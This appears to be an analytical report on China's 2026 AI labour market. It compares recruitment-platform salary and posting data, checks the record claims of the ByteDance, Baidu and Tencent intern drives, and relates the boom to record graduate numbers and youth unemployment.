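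Some of the difference arises because a few very high salaries can raise an average while hardly moving the median, which is the salary in the middle. But 51job's algorithm specialists typically earned just over 28,000 yuan, and its research directors, department heads and industry experts averaged nearly 55,000, which was still less than the average for AI jobs on Maimai.

The gap extends beyond AI jobs. All new-economy postings on Maimai averaged 49,600 yuan a month in January to April 2026, almost double 51job's median for AI jobs. Employers on Maimai mostly wanted experienced people in highly paid parts of the labour market, for AI and other jobs alike. Liepin's jobs requiring AI tools averaged 273,400 yuan a year, or about 22,800 a month, and algorithm engineers on Zhaopin averaged 20,388 a month. These two averages are closer to what most applicants for AI jobs in China could expect.

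Employers on 51job also had demanding requirements. More than 40% of its AI postings required at least a master's degree, and 60% asked for five to ten years of experience in a particular industry. But its jobs came from 22 sectors, so its data is probably more representative of AI hiring outside the big internet companies.

Pay offers another check on Maimai's count. 财新网's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026) puts average monthly AI pay for January to July at 63,160 yuan, up only 2.74% from 61,474. If companies had suddenly needed almost nine times as many people with scarce skills, they would probably have had to offer much more. Pay may have risen so little because the AI category took in many less specialised jobs, which would hold down the average, or because the number of applicants also rose sharply.

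However, average pay across all new-economy postings rose by 12.13% in January to April. Relabelling cannot explain that rise, because moving a job from one category to another does not change the overall average. Employers must have offered more for the same work or advertised a larger share of highly paid jobs. That share could have grown because they were hiring more real AI specialists.

### The figure that fits the interns

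The right measure depends on which workers you are asking about. For experienced technology workers, Maimai's data on postings that ask for AI skills are more useful than its count of AI positions. Boss Zhipin's and PwC's data are more useful for the wider market, and only PwC's series compares recent demand with the peak of 2021 and 2022. Zhaopin's 12.4% figure covers companies in the AI industry, including their accountants and salespeople. None of these measures covers students looking for internships at ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu.

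Maimai's campus figure is the closest match for the intern drives. AI postings in campus recruitment rose by 47.3% in January to May 2026, when all three companies launched their drives. Unlike Maimai's figures for 2025, its campus figures are consistent with each other. AI postings began at 26.41% of the campus market and grew by 47.3% while the market grew by 3.56%, which works out to the 37.56% share that Maimai reported for 2026. The base is also large enough that a few misclassified advertisements would make little difference.

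For every 1,000 campus postings in early 2025, there were 1,036 a year later. Within that total, AI postings rose from 264 to 389, or by about half, while other postings fell from 736 to 647, or by 12%.

Zhaopin's figure for graduate AI engineers shows growth of 39.2%, not far from Maimai's 47.3%. Du (2026) reports in *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan* that Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, increased its demand for AI staff by more than 50% in its recruitment of 2027 graduates. The article also cites a 51job survey of 6,352 companies, in which nearly 30% were recruiting AI talent on campus. Of those, 56.8% had increased their demand since the previous year, so only about one in six of the surveyed companies was looking for more AI graduates than before.

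The campus figure still has limits. Maimai published it in a report on students from leading universities, and the opportunities were concentrated in a few cities. In Beijing, 49.5% of new campus postings were AI jobs, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with 39% in Shanghai. Maimai's entry-level AI jobs can also pay far more than is typical. In 2025, more than half offered over 50,000 yuan a month, about three times the average Zhaopin gave for graduate AI engineers in spring 2026. English and Chinese accounts of the campus report don't make clear whether it counted internships or only graduate jobs, so 47.3% is best read as growth in the market that interns hoped to enter.

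## How large were the intern drives, and were they records?

ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent together advertised more than 22,000 internships in March 2026. Baidu's drive was about two-thirds larger than its 2025 drive, so its claim to a record is credible. ByteDance's claim to a record covers only conversion internships. Tencent offered roughly as many places as it had planned for 2025, and it didn't call the drive a record in its notice to students.

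| Company | Spring 2026 drive | Earlier drive for comparison | Claim to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | More than 7,000 conversion internships | More than 7,000 jobs (spring 2021) | Largest drive for conversion internships |
| Baidu | More than 5,000 summer internships | More than 3,000 summer internships (2025) | Largest intern intake |
| Tencent | More than 10,000 internships | 10,000 internships (2025 target) | None in its 2026 notice |

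Each company gave only a round minimum. "More than 10,000" could mean 10,050 or 12,000, so outsiders can't detect a small change from one year to the next.

Tencent also recruited from a window of graduation dates four months longer than ByteDance's, so it could offer more places without seeking more people from each year's class.

### ByteDance's record for conversion internships

ByteDance offered more than 4,800 places in R&D and more than 800 in product, the work of deciding what an app or service should do. Together these make up about 80% of the 7,000 places, leaving about 1,400 for the other six areas of work.

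These figures don't quite match CnTechPost's report of the launch, which puts R&D at 60% of the plan. If the 4,800 R&D places were 60% of the plan, the total would be 8,000. ByteDance may have planned for closer to 8,000 interns than 7,000, or someone may have rounded the R&D share down from 69%.

CnTechPost also called the drive the largest intern recruitment in ByteDance's history, but it left out the word "conversion". ByteDance's claim doesn't cover the interns that Chinese internet companies take on throughout the year to help with everyday work, often with no promise of being considered for a permanent job. ByteDance may therefore have recruited more interns overall in an earlier year.

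It is also unclear by how much ByteDance beat its old record, because CnTechPost, Liu and the Internet Info Agency all give the new total but not the previous one.

The drive looks less exceptional beside ByteDance's campus recruitment five years earlier. *ByteDance offers more than 7,000 jobs in spring campus recruiting* (Huang, 2021) described openings in 21 Chinese cities, in work ranging from R&D to sales and teaching. The 2021 drive was larger than any spring drive before it, and ByteDance was growing fast at the time, from 60,000 employees to 100,000 in a single year.

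The 2026 drive therefore advertised roughly as many places as one from the previous boom, but it committed ByteDance to less. Huang's figure was for jobs, whereas a successful applicant in 2026 got an internship and, if ByteDance's own forecast was right, a slightly better than even chance of a job afterwards.

In July 2026, TMTPost's *互联网企业集中释放超20万岗位* reported that ByteDance had listed about 7,000 openings in a month of online recruitment organised by the labour ministry. They included general operations and management jobs as well as work on large models and AI search. These are not the same 7,000 as the intern places, and the two figures should not be added together.

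### Baidu's summer intake

Baidu's record is the easiest to test because the company ran a similar drive a year earlier. In March 2025 it offered more than 3,000 summer internships, 87% of them in AI-related fields, according to China Daily (2025). In March 2026 it offered more than 5,000, over 90% of them in AI.

Based on the minimum figures, Baidu's AI-related internships rose 72%, from about 2,600 to 4,500, while its other internships rose from about 400 to 500. Nearly all of the growth was therefore in internships that Baidu labels as AI. The 72% increase is well above the 47.3% growth in AI postings across Maimai's campus market, although one company's hiring can easily change faster than a whole market's.

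The comparison with 2025 fits Baidu's claim, and the increase is too large to come from rounding. However, an earlier year could still have had a larger intake.

Baidu also expanded its special internship programmes from three to seven in 2026. Sina's *大厂2025校招季，一场AI人才争夺战* (2026) describes the original three, which Baidu introduced in 2025. Three of Baidu's business groups gave interns AI problems from real customers, along with computing power and engineering support. The seven include one for future management trainees.

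Sina posted that article in June 2026, but it covers the 2025 recruitment season, so the 3,000 internships it says Baidu opened "this March" date from March 2025. A reader who relied on the posting date could conclude that Baidu had cut its programme by 2,000 places, when it had added 2,000.

In spring 2025, Baidu promised 21,000 internships over three years, an average of 7,000 a year. Its largest summer intake ever was some 2,000 places below that average. The promise was not limited to summer internships, so Baidu may offer the rest at other times of year. If it counts only the summer drives, including the one in 2025, it will need to offer about 13,000 places in 2027 to meet the target.

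### What grew at Tencent

In April 2025, TechNode reported that Tencent planned to offer 28,000 internships over three years, 10,000 of them in 2025. Tencent called this its biggest hiring initiative ever. *Tencent launches its largest campus hiring campaign* (Cheng, 2025) described the plan as the company's largest expansion of graduate employment.

Tencent's 2025 record was for a three-year total, and its 2026 drive was the second year of that plan. After taking 10,000 interns in 2025, Tencent needed to average 9,000 a year over the next two years. It slightly exceeded that pace in 2026, which leaves fewer than 8,000 places for 2027, so it could keep its promise with a smaller programme next year.

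Tencent nonetheless reported that technical roles rose 36% and product roles 39% in the 2026 drive, which is hard to reconcile with a total that barely changed. TechNode put technical roles at 60% of the 2025 target, or 6,000 places, so growth of 36% would take them to about 8,160. If the total had stayed at 10,000, all other roles would have had to fall from 4,000 to 1,840, even though product roles were growing.

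Two other explanations would fit the numbers. The total may have been well above 10,000. If non-technical roles had held steady, Tencent would have offered just over 12,000 internships, although it would probably have advertised that many as more than "10,000+". Or Tencent may have missed its 2025 target and measured growth from the smaller number of places it actually opened that year. If it had opened only 8,000, for example, an intake of 10,000 would be an increase of 25%, and the growth in technical and product roles would be less surprising.

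Under all three explanations, technical and product roles grew faster than the rest, so the change in the mix is better established than any growth in the total. Liu also reported a significant increase in Tencent's AI jobs, without giving a number. Yet the drive was open to students in many other fields, and Tencent's notice invited undergraduate, master's and doctoral students to apply for work in design, marketing, operations and administration as well as technology.

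Tencent's campus hiring had slowed in 2024, according to TechNode, so its 2025 target was partly a recovery. In 2020, during an earlier expansion, the company hired 5,000 graduates in one drive. Tencent would need to hire half of its 10,000 interns full-time to match that.

### Pay and the chance of a job

ByteDance offered its top rate of 500 yuan a day only to interns in R&D and product. Liu gives a range of 100 to just over 400 yuan for other posts. At the bottom of that range, an intern would earn about 2,200 yuan a month, a fifth of what a programmer in the same intake could earn.

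A few students could expect much more. ByteDance's Seed team, which develops its large models, opened its own campus recruitment on 1 April. Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026) reported that new graduates and outstanding interns could receive "Doubao shares", virtual stock that ByteDance created to keep its large-model specialists.

For most interns, the chance of a permanent job was probably worth more than the daily pay. ByteDance expected more than half of its interns to get permanent jobs. At exactly half, 7,000 internships would lead to 3,500 permanent jobs, or about 4,000 if the real total was closer to 8,000 internships. About 2,400 of those jobs would be in R&D if its interns were hired at the same rate as the rest, but ByteDance gave only an overall rate, and teams may differ a great deal.

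The conversion rate was a forecast made before the interns had started work. Neither CnTechPost nor Liu explains whether an intern counts as converted on receiving an offer or only on accepting it. The two counts could differ, since good interns may well have offers from several companies. If ByteDance filled 7,000 places, made offers to 55% of its interns, and 80% of those students accepted, it would gain 3,080 employees. Its conversion rate would be 55% if offers were counted, which would beat its target, but 44% if only acceptances were counted, which would miss it.

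Even 3,000 would be a large number for ByteDance. Liao (2025), in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%*, reported that the company wanted more than 5,000 graduates from the class of 2026, up from roughly 4,000 the year before. The 3,500 jobs implied by the conversion rate equal about 70% of that target. If ByteDance counts converted interns towards its graduate total, it could hire most of its graduates through internships, leaving far fewer places for students who first apply in the autumn. If it counts them separately, total graduate hiring would be considerably larger than either number.

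Meituan, a food delivery and local services company, relied less on internships. Liu reported that the company planned to hire 6,000 graduates from the class of 2026 and to open more than 3,000 conversion internships for the class of 2027.

Baidu and Tencent made vaguer promises. Baidu made its promise to outstanding interns, so it could keep it at almost any conversion rate. Tencent's notice advertises work on real projects and a personal mentor but doesn't state pay or a conversion rate. TechNode reported that in 2024 the share of Tencent interns who went on to full-time jobs varied widely between teams. A student comparing the three drives in March could estimate the rough odds of a full-time job only for ByteDance.

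### What companies call "AI-related"

Baidu claimed that more than 90% of its internships were AI-related, and other companies made similar claims, but each used its own definition. There is no common standard, and a company that wants to attract ambitious students and impress investors has good reasons to apply the label broadly.

Journalists sometimes stretch the label further. For example, CnTechPost reported that technical roles made up 85% of the openings in Ant Group's spring campus recruitment, and that over 70% of those technical roles were directly related to AI, or about 60% of all openings. But Liu gave the AI share as over 70% of all Ant's offers, and CnTechPost made much the same claim in the summary at the top of its article.

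Even 60% is more than three times the share of Ant's new postings that met Maimai's definition over most of 2025. Campus recruitment leans more towards technical work, and the figures are several months apart, but the gap is so large that Ant probably also uses a looser definition.

Accounts of Alibaba's recruitment for the class of 2026 also disagree. TechNode reported that 80% of Alibaba's campus roles were in AI, while 勃潺, reporting on the opening of the drive, said nearly half were. One figure may cover only some of the group's many separately run businesses.

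By August 2026, when the companies were recruiting graduates of the class of 2027, the AI share of job openings had risen so high that it gave applicants little information. People's Daily's *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt as industry shifts* (2026) put it at more than 80% for Alibaba and more than 90% for Baidu. *大厂AI人才争夺战* (陈杨园, 2026) reported that all openings at Taotian, Alibaba's domestic shopping business, were for AI work. They included AI visual designers, AI experience designers and AI business analysts. The titles alone don't show whether these are new kinds of work or the design and analysis jobs that a shopping site has always needed, done with different tools.

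ByteDance did not give an AI share for its interns, but a later count of its vacancies for experienced workers suggests what that share might be. For *字节凶猛*, the technology writer 卫夕 (2026) had an AI model collect all 11,187 such listings on ByteDance's Chinese recruitment site on 5 October. A search for "AI" returned 4,791 of them, or 42.8%. The share was 58.2% in design, 52.9% in R&D and 50.4% in product.

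If the R&D internships had the same mix, very roughly 2,500 of the 4,800 would have involved AI. The number could be higher, because student jobs may lean more towards AI. It could also be lower, because the AI share of ByteDance's newly posted vacancies had been rising and so was probably smaller in March.

A keyword search can also overcount AI jobs, since it can pick up advertisements that mention AI only in passing. 卫夕's results included jobs helping to sell AI products to other companies. About 24% of the AI listings involved preparing data or evaluating models, and some of these were for teachers and annotators who would grade a model's answers to secondary-school questions. The Seed team had only 257 vacancies. Its spring campus drive aimed to recruit about 100 people from the class of 2027, while the company as a whole was looking for 7,000 interns.

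The term "AI" is perhaps most likely to mislead students when the job is annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. Tencent's *腾讯运营子公司 2026 届实习生招聘简章* advertised 150 internships in Chengdu, in a department that prepares data for the company's large models. Most of the roles consist of labelling text, images, video, code or 3D objects and checking the quality of other people's labels. One role required applicants to be comfortable with repetitive work.

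This is AI work, because models depend on such data, and some of it is highly skilled. The legal role required a master's degree and a pass in the national legal qualification exam. A model-evaluation role favoured people with first-author papers at leading machine-learning conferences. But several of the text roles were open to graduates in any subject, and none of the labelling jobs involves designing a model.

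The interns would sign contracts with a Tencent subsidiary and earn 350 yuan a day. After graduation they could move to a regular contract at 10,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. That salary is at most a quarter of Maimai's average for AI positions at the time.

These 150 places were probably not among the 10,000, because the notice was for the class of 2026 and Tencent's main drive was for students graduating from September 2026 onwards. They still show how wide a range of work one company can truthfully advertise to students as AI.

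## What work was on offer, and why did companies want it now?

Most of the new AI jobs involved building products with existing models, and far fewer involved developing models. Employers mainly wanted experienced engineers, although China's leading AI developers were more willing than their American rivals to hire new graduates. OpenClaw's popularity increased demand for people who could build agents. But AI hiring was already rising, and Tencent and Baidu had committed to large intern programmes a year earlier.

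### Applications ahead of models

Application development accounted for 61% of Maimai's AI postings from January to July 2026, compared with 25% for underlying models and infrastructure and 14% for business functions. In China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026), Lin Fan warned employers against equating AI talent with model researchers. He argued that most companies have little need for model specialists who earn 10 million yuan a year (about $1.49 million), and need people who can build agents and fit them into everyday work.

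Maimai's changing categories make its growth rates unreliable, but other research found the same shift towards applications. 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026) describes a study by Liepin and Tsinghua University, which found that basic algorithms and models fell from about 50% of demand for AI workers in 2022 to 20%. A study in *Technology in Society* of more than a million Chinese AI postings from 2018 to 2025, cited by China Daily, found that AI recruitment had become more specialised and more focused on engineering, and that demand for deployment skills rose as generative AI spread.

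The share of model jobs may have fallen because companies added many other AI jobs while still looking for about as many model specialists as before. AI postings on Boss Zhipin rose about 2.6-fold between 2022 and 2025. If demand on Liepin grew at a similar rate, every 100 AI jobs in 2022 became 260, and the number of model jobs among them would have gone from 50 to 52 (20% of 260).

Companies with more than 1,000 employees still accounted for nearly two-thirds of Maimai's AI postings. Postings from companies with fewer than 100 employees grew fastest, by 1,041%, but their share rose only from about 9% to 11.86%.

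### What the main jobs involve

A large-model algorithm engineer chooses a model's structure and training methods, runs experiments and measures whether each change helps. During pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or perform particular tasks. In its recruitment notice for the class of 2027, ByteDance Seed (2026) describes an intern who used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to combine several specialist abilities in one general model.

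In *AI人才薪酬飙升* (孙欣, 2026), Lin Fan said that someone whose algorithms save 10% of a company's computing power might save it billions of dollars. Only the few companies that spend tens of billions on computing could save that much, which helps explain why pay at the top of this profession is so far above the average.

An agent developer builds the software that lets a model carry out a task. An agent comparing suppliers, for example, might search the web, open price lists, fill in a spreadsheet and check the totals. The model chooses each step, while the developer's software gives it access to the web and the spreadsheet, records its actions and stops it from opening files it shouldn't. Developers call this software a harness. 量子位's *DeepSeek缺Agent人才缺疯了！负责人各种贴广告* (2026) compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to its steering wheel, gearbox and brakes. In June, DeepSeek was looking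 for people to work on agents' long-term memory and on systems in which several agents share a task. It accepted interns for the research and engineering jobs.

Training a large model can occupy thousands of expensive chips at once, and they sit idle if data reaches them too slowly or one failed machine stops the rest. High-performance computing engineers try to prevent this. 席少珂, a Zhejiang University graduate who received an offer for a related network job at Alibaba Cloud, told 环球网 that the work includes designing faster routes for data and making sure the data switches routes automatically when a server fails.

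China's mixture of chips makes this work harder. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) describes a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. Another ByteDance advertisement favoured people who knew Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Working with both requires two sets of specialist knowledge. Some start-ups are also building their own data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a job at one in Inner Mongolia.

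At a bank, a forward-deployed engineer might connect an agent to the loan records, find out how staff process applications, change that procedure and check that the agent's results are correct. The engineer has to write software and understand the customer's business.

Maimai's business group covers people who use AI in jobs such as sales, operations and human resources. Lin Fan judges their ability by whether they can get an agent to work by itself for more than an hour, 赵雯琪 reported. To do this, a person must set a clear goal, give the agent sensible limits and arrange for it to check its own work, none of which necessarily requires programming.

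Students needed some of the same knowledge. According to Li, Maimai analysed campus job descriptions from January to May and found that employers most often wanted skills in large language models, followed by agents and deep learning. Makers of advanced equipment and smart factories were also recruiting, and accounted for 21% of campus demand for AI engineers on Zhaopin.

### Pay and scarcity

The table shows average advertised pay. The first two figures appear in 孙欣's article, and the three for business functions appear in 赵雯琪's. The Shanghai government published the last figure, which is for jobs open to new graduates.

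| Role | Average monthly pay (yuan) | Platform and period |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and heads of AI | 132,796 | Maimai, Jan–Apr 2026 |
| Algorithm researchers | 74,441 | Maimai, Jan–Apr 2026 |
| AI jobs in operations | 48,120 | Maimai, Jan–Jul 2026 |
| AI jobs in sales | 42,817 | Maimai, Jan–Jul 2026 |
| AI jobs in human resources and headhunting | 38,168 | Maimai, Jan–Jul 2026 |
| Graduate AI engineers | 17,038 | Zhaopin, three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival |

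AI scientists and heads of AI were the only group to average more than 100,000 yuan, and a few individuals could get far more. 孙欣 cites media reports that Guo Daya, a central contributor to DeepSeek's models, joined ByteDance in April on a package worth around 100 million yuan a year. Alibaba and Tencent had also tried to recruit Guo.

According to Maimai, AI jobs paid 27.8% more than similar jobs without AI in sales, 20.3% more in operations and 17.5% more in human resources. If the comparison is with other jobs in the same function, a sales job without AI paid about 33,500 yuan. But average pay for AI jobs in all three functions was below the 49,600 yuan average for all new-economy postings on Maimai from January to April.

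Agent specialists could earn about as much as model researchers. 紫牛新闻's *月薪最高20万，脉脉上线AI人才节* (2026) reports that in October Kuaishou, a video app company, offered up to 90,000 yuan a month for an expert in agent algorithms. Tencent offered between 60,000 and 90,000 yuan for a researcher on algorithms that generate content. Maimai chose to promote these jobs, so they probably pay better than most.

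China Daily listed seven openings per candidate for high-performance computing engineers. It also listed shortages in cloud computing, navigation algorithms and the software that lets a robot map its surroundings while working out its own position. People usually learn these engineering skills by working on large or physical systems, which universities can't easily provide.

Estimates for AI workers in general are lower. Zhaopin counted 2.24 vacancies for every AI engineer looking for work in the second quarter, according to Global Times. Chen Changsheng, deputy director of the State Council Research Office, which advises China's central government, put the ratio at 3.5 to one for AI as a whole, GMT8 Press reported in March. The two numbers cover different groups, and neither report defines a qualified candidate.

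The shortage did not extend to the whole new economy, where Maimai had about two candidates for each opening from January to April, Li reported. Companies could therefore struggle to hire one kind of engineer while turning away most applicants for other jobs.

### How much experience did employers want?

The best evidence on getting a job at China's leading AI developers comes from Wu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They collected postings from six companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) and read the job descriptions for clues to each company's plans. They also compared the requirements with those at four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind). The data on location and experience are a snapshot from 23 June 2026. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so the overall results mostly describe the other five Chinese companies.

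Jobs at China's leading developers are concentrated in a few places, though they are more spread out than in the United States. Of the Chinese postings that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% listed Beijing. In the United States, about 85% of postings at the leading developers were in San Francisco.

The choice of companies affects this map. Shenzhen has the third-most AI postings on Maimai but isn't among the three main hubs, probably because the sample didn't include Tencent and Huawei. Application jobs also seem more widely spread than jobs at the leading developers. Beijing had only 19.6% of the AI-agent postings that Zhaopin counted after the Spring Festival, and the top five cities together had less than half.

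Wu and colleagues found that the Chinese companies required at least 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at the American ones. For technical jobs that gave a range, the researchers used the lower end.

Much of the gap comes from Chinese postings that state no requirement. The averages count these as requiring zero years, according to one of the study's notes. Among postings that give a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years and the American average is still 5.5, so the gap shrinks from 3.9 years to 2.1.

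According to a second note, attached to the study's chart, the researchers instead counted campus postings as zero and left out any other posting without a stated requirement. This is the better rule, because campus jobs are open to people who have never worked, whereas a company that states no requirement may prefer to discuss experience at the interview. The study doesn't make clear which rule produced the 1.6. Under either rule, slightly more than half of the Chinese postings in the average must have counted as zero, since 1.6 is a little under half of 3.4.

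Maimai's data at first seem to contradict this picture of an industry open to beginners. More than 70% of its new-economy postings required at least three years of experience, and postings for people with less than a year had fallen by about 20%. Because total postings grew, the share for these beginners fell by about 29%.

Both results can be true. For example, an AI company might have 100 jobs: 50 campus jobs that need no experience, 35 jobs that require four years and 15 that require two. The average for all 100 is 1.7 years, close to Wu and colleagues' figure. The average for the 50 that require experience is 3.4 years, the same as their figure for postings with a stated number, and 70% of those 50 require at least three years, as on Maimai. Someone who looked only at those 50 jobs would think the company hired almost no beginners, even though half its jobs need no experience.

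Maimai's report was about experienced hiring, while Wu and colleagues took postings directly from companies' careers sites, where campus jobs made up nearly 20% of the Chinese engineering roles. Maimai's figure also covers all new-economy jobs at a much wider range of employers. The studies make different comparisons too, so Chinese developers can require less experience than American ones in June 2026 even if Chinese employers in general had become less open to beginners than a year earlier.

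DeepSeek has sought both new graduates and experienced engineers. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it hires for ability rather than experience, according to Wu and colleagues. But 智东西's *DeepSeek急招150人，会用Agent成了硬性要求* (2026) reports that in September the company advertised about 150 engineering jobs for people with two to ten years of experience. DeepSeek treated the drive as experienced hiring but also welcomed new graduates in the notice. Wu and colleagues' method would record a job with a two-to-ten-year range as requiring two years of experience.

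### Did OpenClaw start the boom?

OpenClaw gave many people their first look at an agent doing useful work on a computer. Lin Fan credited it with showing whole industries the practical value of AI, and thought it had shifted competition towards people who build applications. Zhaopin's fivefold rise in agent jobs after the Spring Festival indicates that OpenClaw affected demand for those jobs, but it cannot explain most of the increase in AI postings.

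OpenClaw came too late. Zhaopin dated its release to February 2026, although the release history in 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) suggests that the first version appeared in late November 2025. Its popularity grew fastest in February and March, when about 5,900 people a day bookmarked it on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Maimai's twelvefold rise covers January and February together. If AI postings in January 2026 had been no higher than a year earlier, and the two months had been equally busy in 2025, February's postings would have had to reach almost 25 times their 2025 level to produce that rise, despite a long holiday that month. Lin Fan told 孙欣 that demand for AI talent had already grown more than tenfold in 2025. That figure has its own problems, but Boss Zhipin's data also show AI hiring accelerating that year.

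The mix of jobs is further evidence against OpenClaw as the main cause of the boom. Agent developers were the most sought-after application specialists in January to July, but China Daily reports that agent-development postings grew 436%, while AI positions as a whole grew 789%. Agent developers' share of Maimai's AI postings therefore fell by about 40%. Some agent work may have gone to people with other titles, such as forward-deployed engineers. Even so, if OpenClaw had caused the boom, the job most closely linked to it would probably have gained share.

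Zhaopin's figures also suggest that demand rose much more for agent jobs than across the AI industry. Caixin's *Humanoid Robots and AI Agents Drive Spring Hiring in China, Report Says* (2026) reports that agent postings rose more than fivefold in the month after the holiday, while postings in the AI industry rose by only 16.9%. The two figures cover different groups of jobs, since many agent jobs were in other industries.

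Interest in OpenClaw then faded much faster than interest in hiring. 虎嗅网 found that weekly downloads passed 1.5 million in mid-March but had fallen back to their pre-craze level by the end of August. By then, a rival, Hermes Agent, was attracting more than ten times as many new bookmarks a week as OpenClaw. Developers had moved to other agents, and companies kept recruiting people to build those agents.

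DeepSeek's September drive had a more ordinary cause. Cui Tianyi, who leads its harness team, said the company's data, machines, training runs and tests had grown so much that its existing systems couldn't meet future needs. The explanation comes from the company itself, but it is specific, not especially flattering, and consistent with the shortage of engineers who can run large computer systems.

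OpenClaw probably had even less influence on the number of internships. ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent opened their drives within weeks of its surge in popularity, and large companies rarely create thousands of places that quickly. Tencent and Baidu had set their three-year targets in spring 2025, before OpenClaw appeared. OpenClaw may have changed what some interns worked on, but Global Times reported that ByteDance did not add the agent developer role to its graduate recruitment until August.

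### Competition for users and graduates

Chinese technology companies were also competing to make the country's most popular AI app, and ByteDance already had a leading product in Doubao. To compete, a company needs researchers to improve its model, engineers to serve millions of users and product managers to decide what the app should do.

ByteDance's later recruitment fits this explanation. In its August graduate recruitment drive, product vacancies rose 20% and more than half were for AI products, according to Global Times. Seed's spring notice included research on memory, personalisation and search to improve ByteDance's apps. But neither source directly links the 7,000 internships to competition between apps, and only about 800 of those places were in product.

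The contest explains less of the hiring in the wider market. Wu and colleagues compared sales and marketing jobs at three start-ups. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted marketing staff, as one would expect of companies seeking individual users. Z.ai mostly wanted salespeople for business customers, and it earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own systems. The fastest-growing technical job on Maimai, forward-deployed engineer, also mainly serves businesses.

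There is better evidence that companies wanted to reach scarce graduates before their rivals did. A doctoral student in computer science at Tsinghua University told 孙欣 that large companies had been calling two or three times a month since September 2025 to arrange internship interviews. Industry insiders said ByteDance had contact details for almost all top graduating students and wanted its recruiters to reach as many as possible. Recruiters for Top Seed, ByteDance's programme for elite researchers, found researchers through their papers and phoned them one by one.

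The recruitment calendar supports those accounts, which come mostly from unnamed people. Seed's April campaign accepted interns who would graduate in September 2027 or later, after the class ByteDance's main intern drive targeted. Baidu began recruiting 2027 graduates on 9 July, almost four weeks before ByteDance. Companies would have little reason to start so early if they could easily find the same people later.

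This motive applies much more strongly to AI researchers than to most interns. ByteDance did not need to hurry to find students for sales or general operations. Interns also could not immediately replace high-performance computing engineers with years of experience, so internships could ease that shortage only later, if enough interns stayed.

ByteDance may also have been recruiting to raise its "talent density", the proportion of exceptionally able people in a team. Seed doesn't use the phrase in its notice, but it promises ambitious researchers computing power, difficult problems and rewards that match their contribution. It also describes a recent graduate who worked on the basic design of a video model and an intern whose research reduced the cost of running Doubao. ByteDance chose these examples for an advertisement, so they show whom it wanted to attract but not how able its recruits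 were on average.

Taking 7,000 interns would not by itself raise ByteDance's talent density, because their abilities would vary widely. Density could rise if ByteDance used the internships as a long test and kept only the strongest half, which would be consistent with its conversion forecast. But no public data show whether converted interns are better than the people it would otherwise have hired. Raising talent density makes more sense as an explanation for Seed's separate drive, which sought about 100 people.

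### Pressure to employ graduates

Chinese officials had good reason to welcome large intern drives, because the country expected a record 12.22 million university graduates in 2025, the year Tencent announced its three-year plan. Cheng reported that Luo Haibo, Tencent's head of recruitment, called job creation a responsibility for a platform company, particularly in such a difficult environment. Luo also gave a business reason, describing the interns as an investment in Tencent's future.

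The government is involved in graduate recruitment. According to Wu and colleagues, the Ministry of Education urges universities to make campus recruitment the main route into work, and one aim of its campaigns is to give every graduate looking for work at least five job listings. By early December, the labour ministry had counted 5.515 million positions for graduates from 264,000 employers, according to a state television report that TMTPost relayed. Wu and colleagues think such policies may partly explain why Chinese AI companies require less experience than American ones.

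These policies show that officials encourage campus hiring, but no direct evidence shows that anyone told ByteDance, Baidu or Tencent how many interns to take. The kinds of internships they added also suggest that business needs mattered more. Nearly all of Baidu's growth was in AI-related internships, and Tencent's technical and product roles grew faster than the rest. A drive meant mainly to help as many graduates as possible would probably have added many more jobs open to students of any subject. Official encouragement may have had more effect on how companies presented their drives, since offering many internships is good publicity when graduates are struggling to find work.

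## What did the boom mean for other job seekers?

The boom gave a small group of technically trained graduates excellent prospects, but it was too small to improve the graduate job market overall. A record number of students graduated from university in 2026, and in August youth unemployment matched its highest level under the current way of counting. Employers also seem to be advertising fewer of the junior office jobs that graduates without AI skills used to take, although the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of a weak economy.

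### A record graduating class

The Ministry of Education expected 12.7 million students to enter the workforce in 2026, nearly 4% more than in 2025, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). The increase alone, roughly 480,000 people, was more than twenty times the number of internships that ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent advertised in March. At the labour ministry's prompting, more than 5,000 companies posted 200,000 vacancies for graduates during a month of online recruitment, according to Ma's *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China* (2026). If all of these vacancies had gone to the class of 2026, they would have employed about one graduate in 64.

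China's official youth unemployment rate covers people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities who are not students. The latest available figure is for October.

| Apr 2026 | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

The youth unemployment rate is usually lowest in June, then jumps as graduates start looking for work. But the 14.9% recorded in June 2026 was already the highest for that month since the government removed students from the figures. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reports that August's 18.9% equalled the record under the current method, which dates from 2024. Xiao Ning of the National Bureau of Statistics pointed out that the summer rise was smaller than in 2025, according to 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). However, the 2026 rise started from a higher rate.

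Youth unemployment was 0.7 percentage points higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, even though AI postings in campus recruitment rose by almost half in the first five months of 2026.

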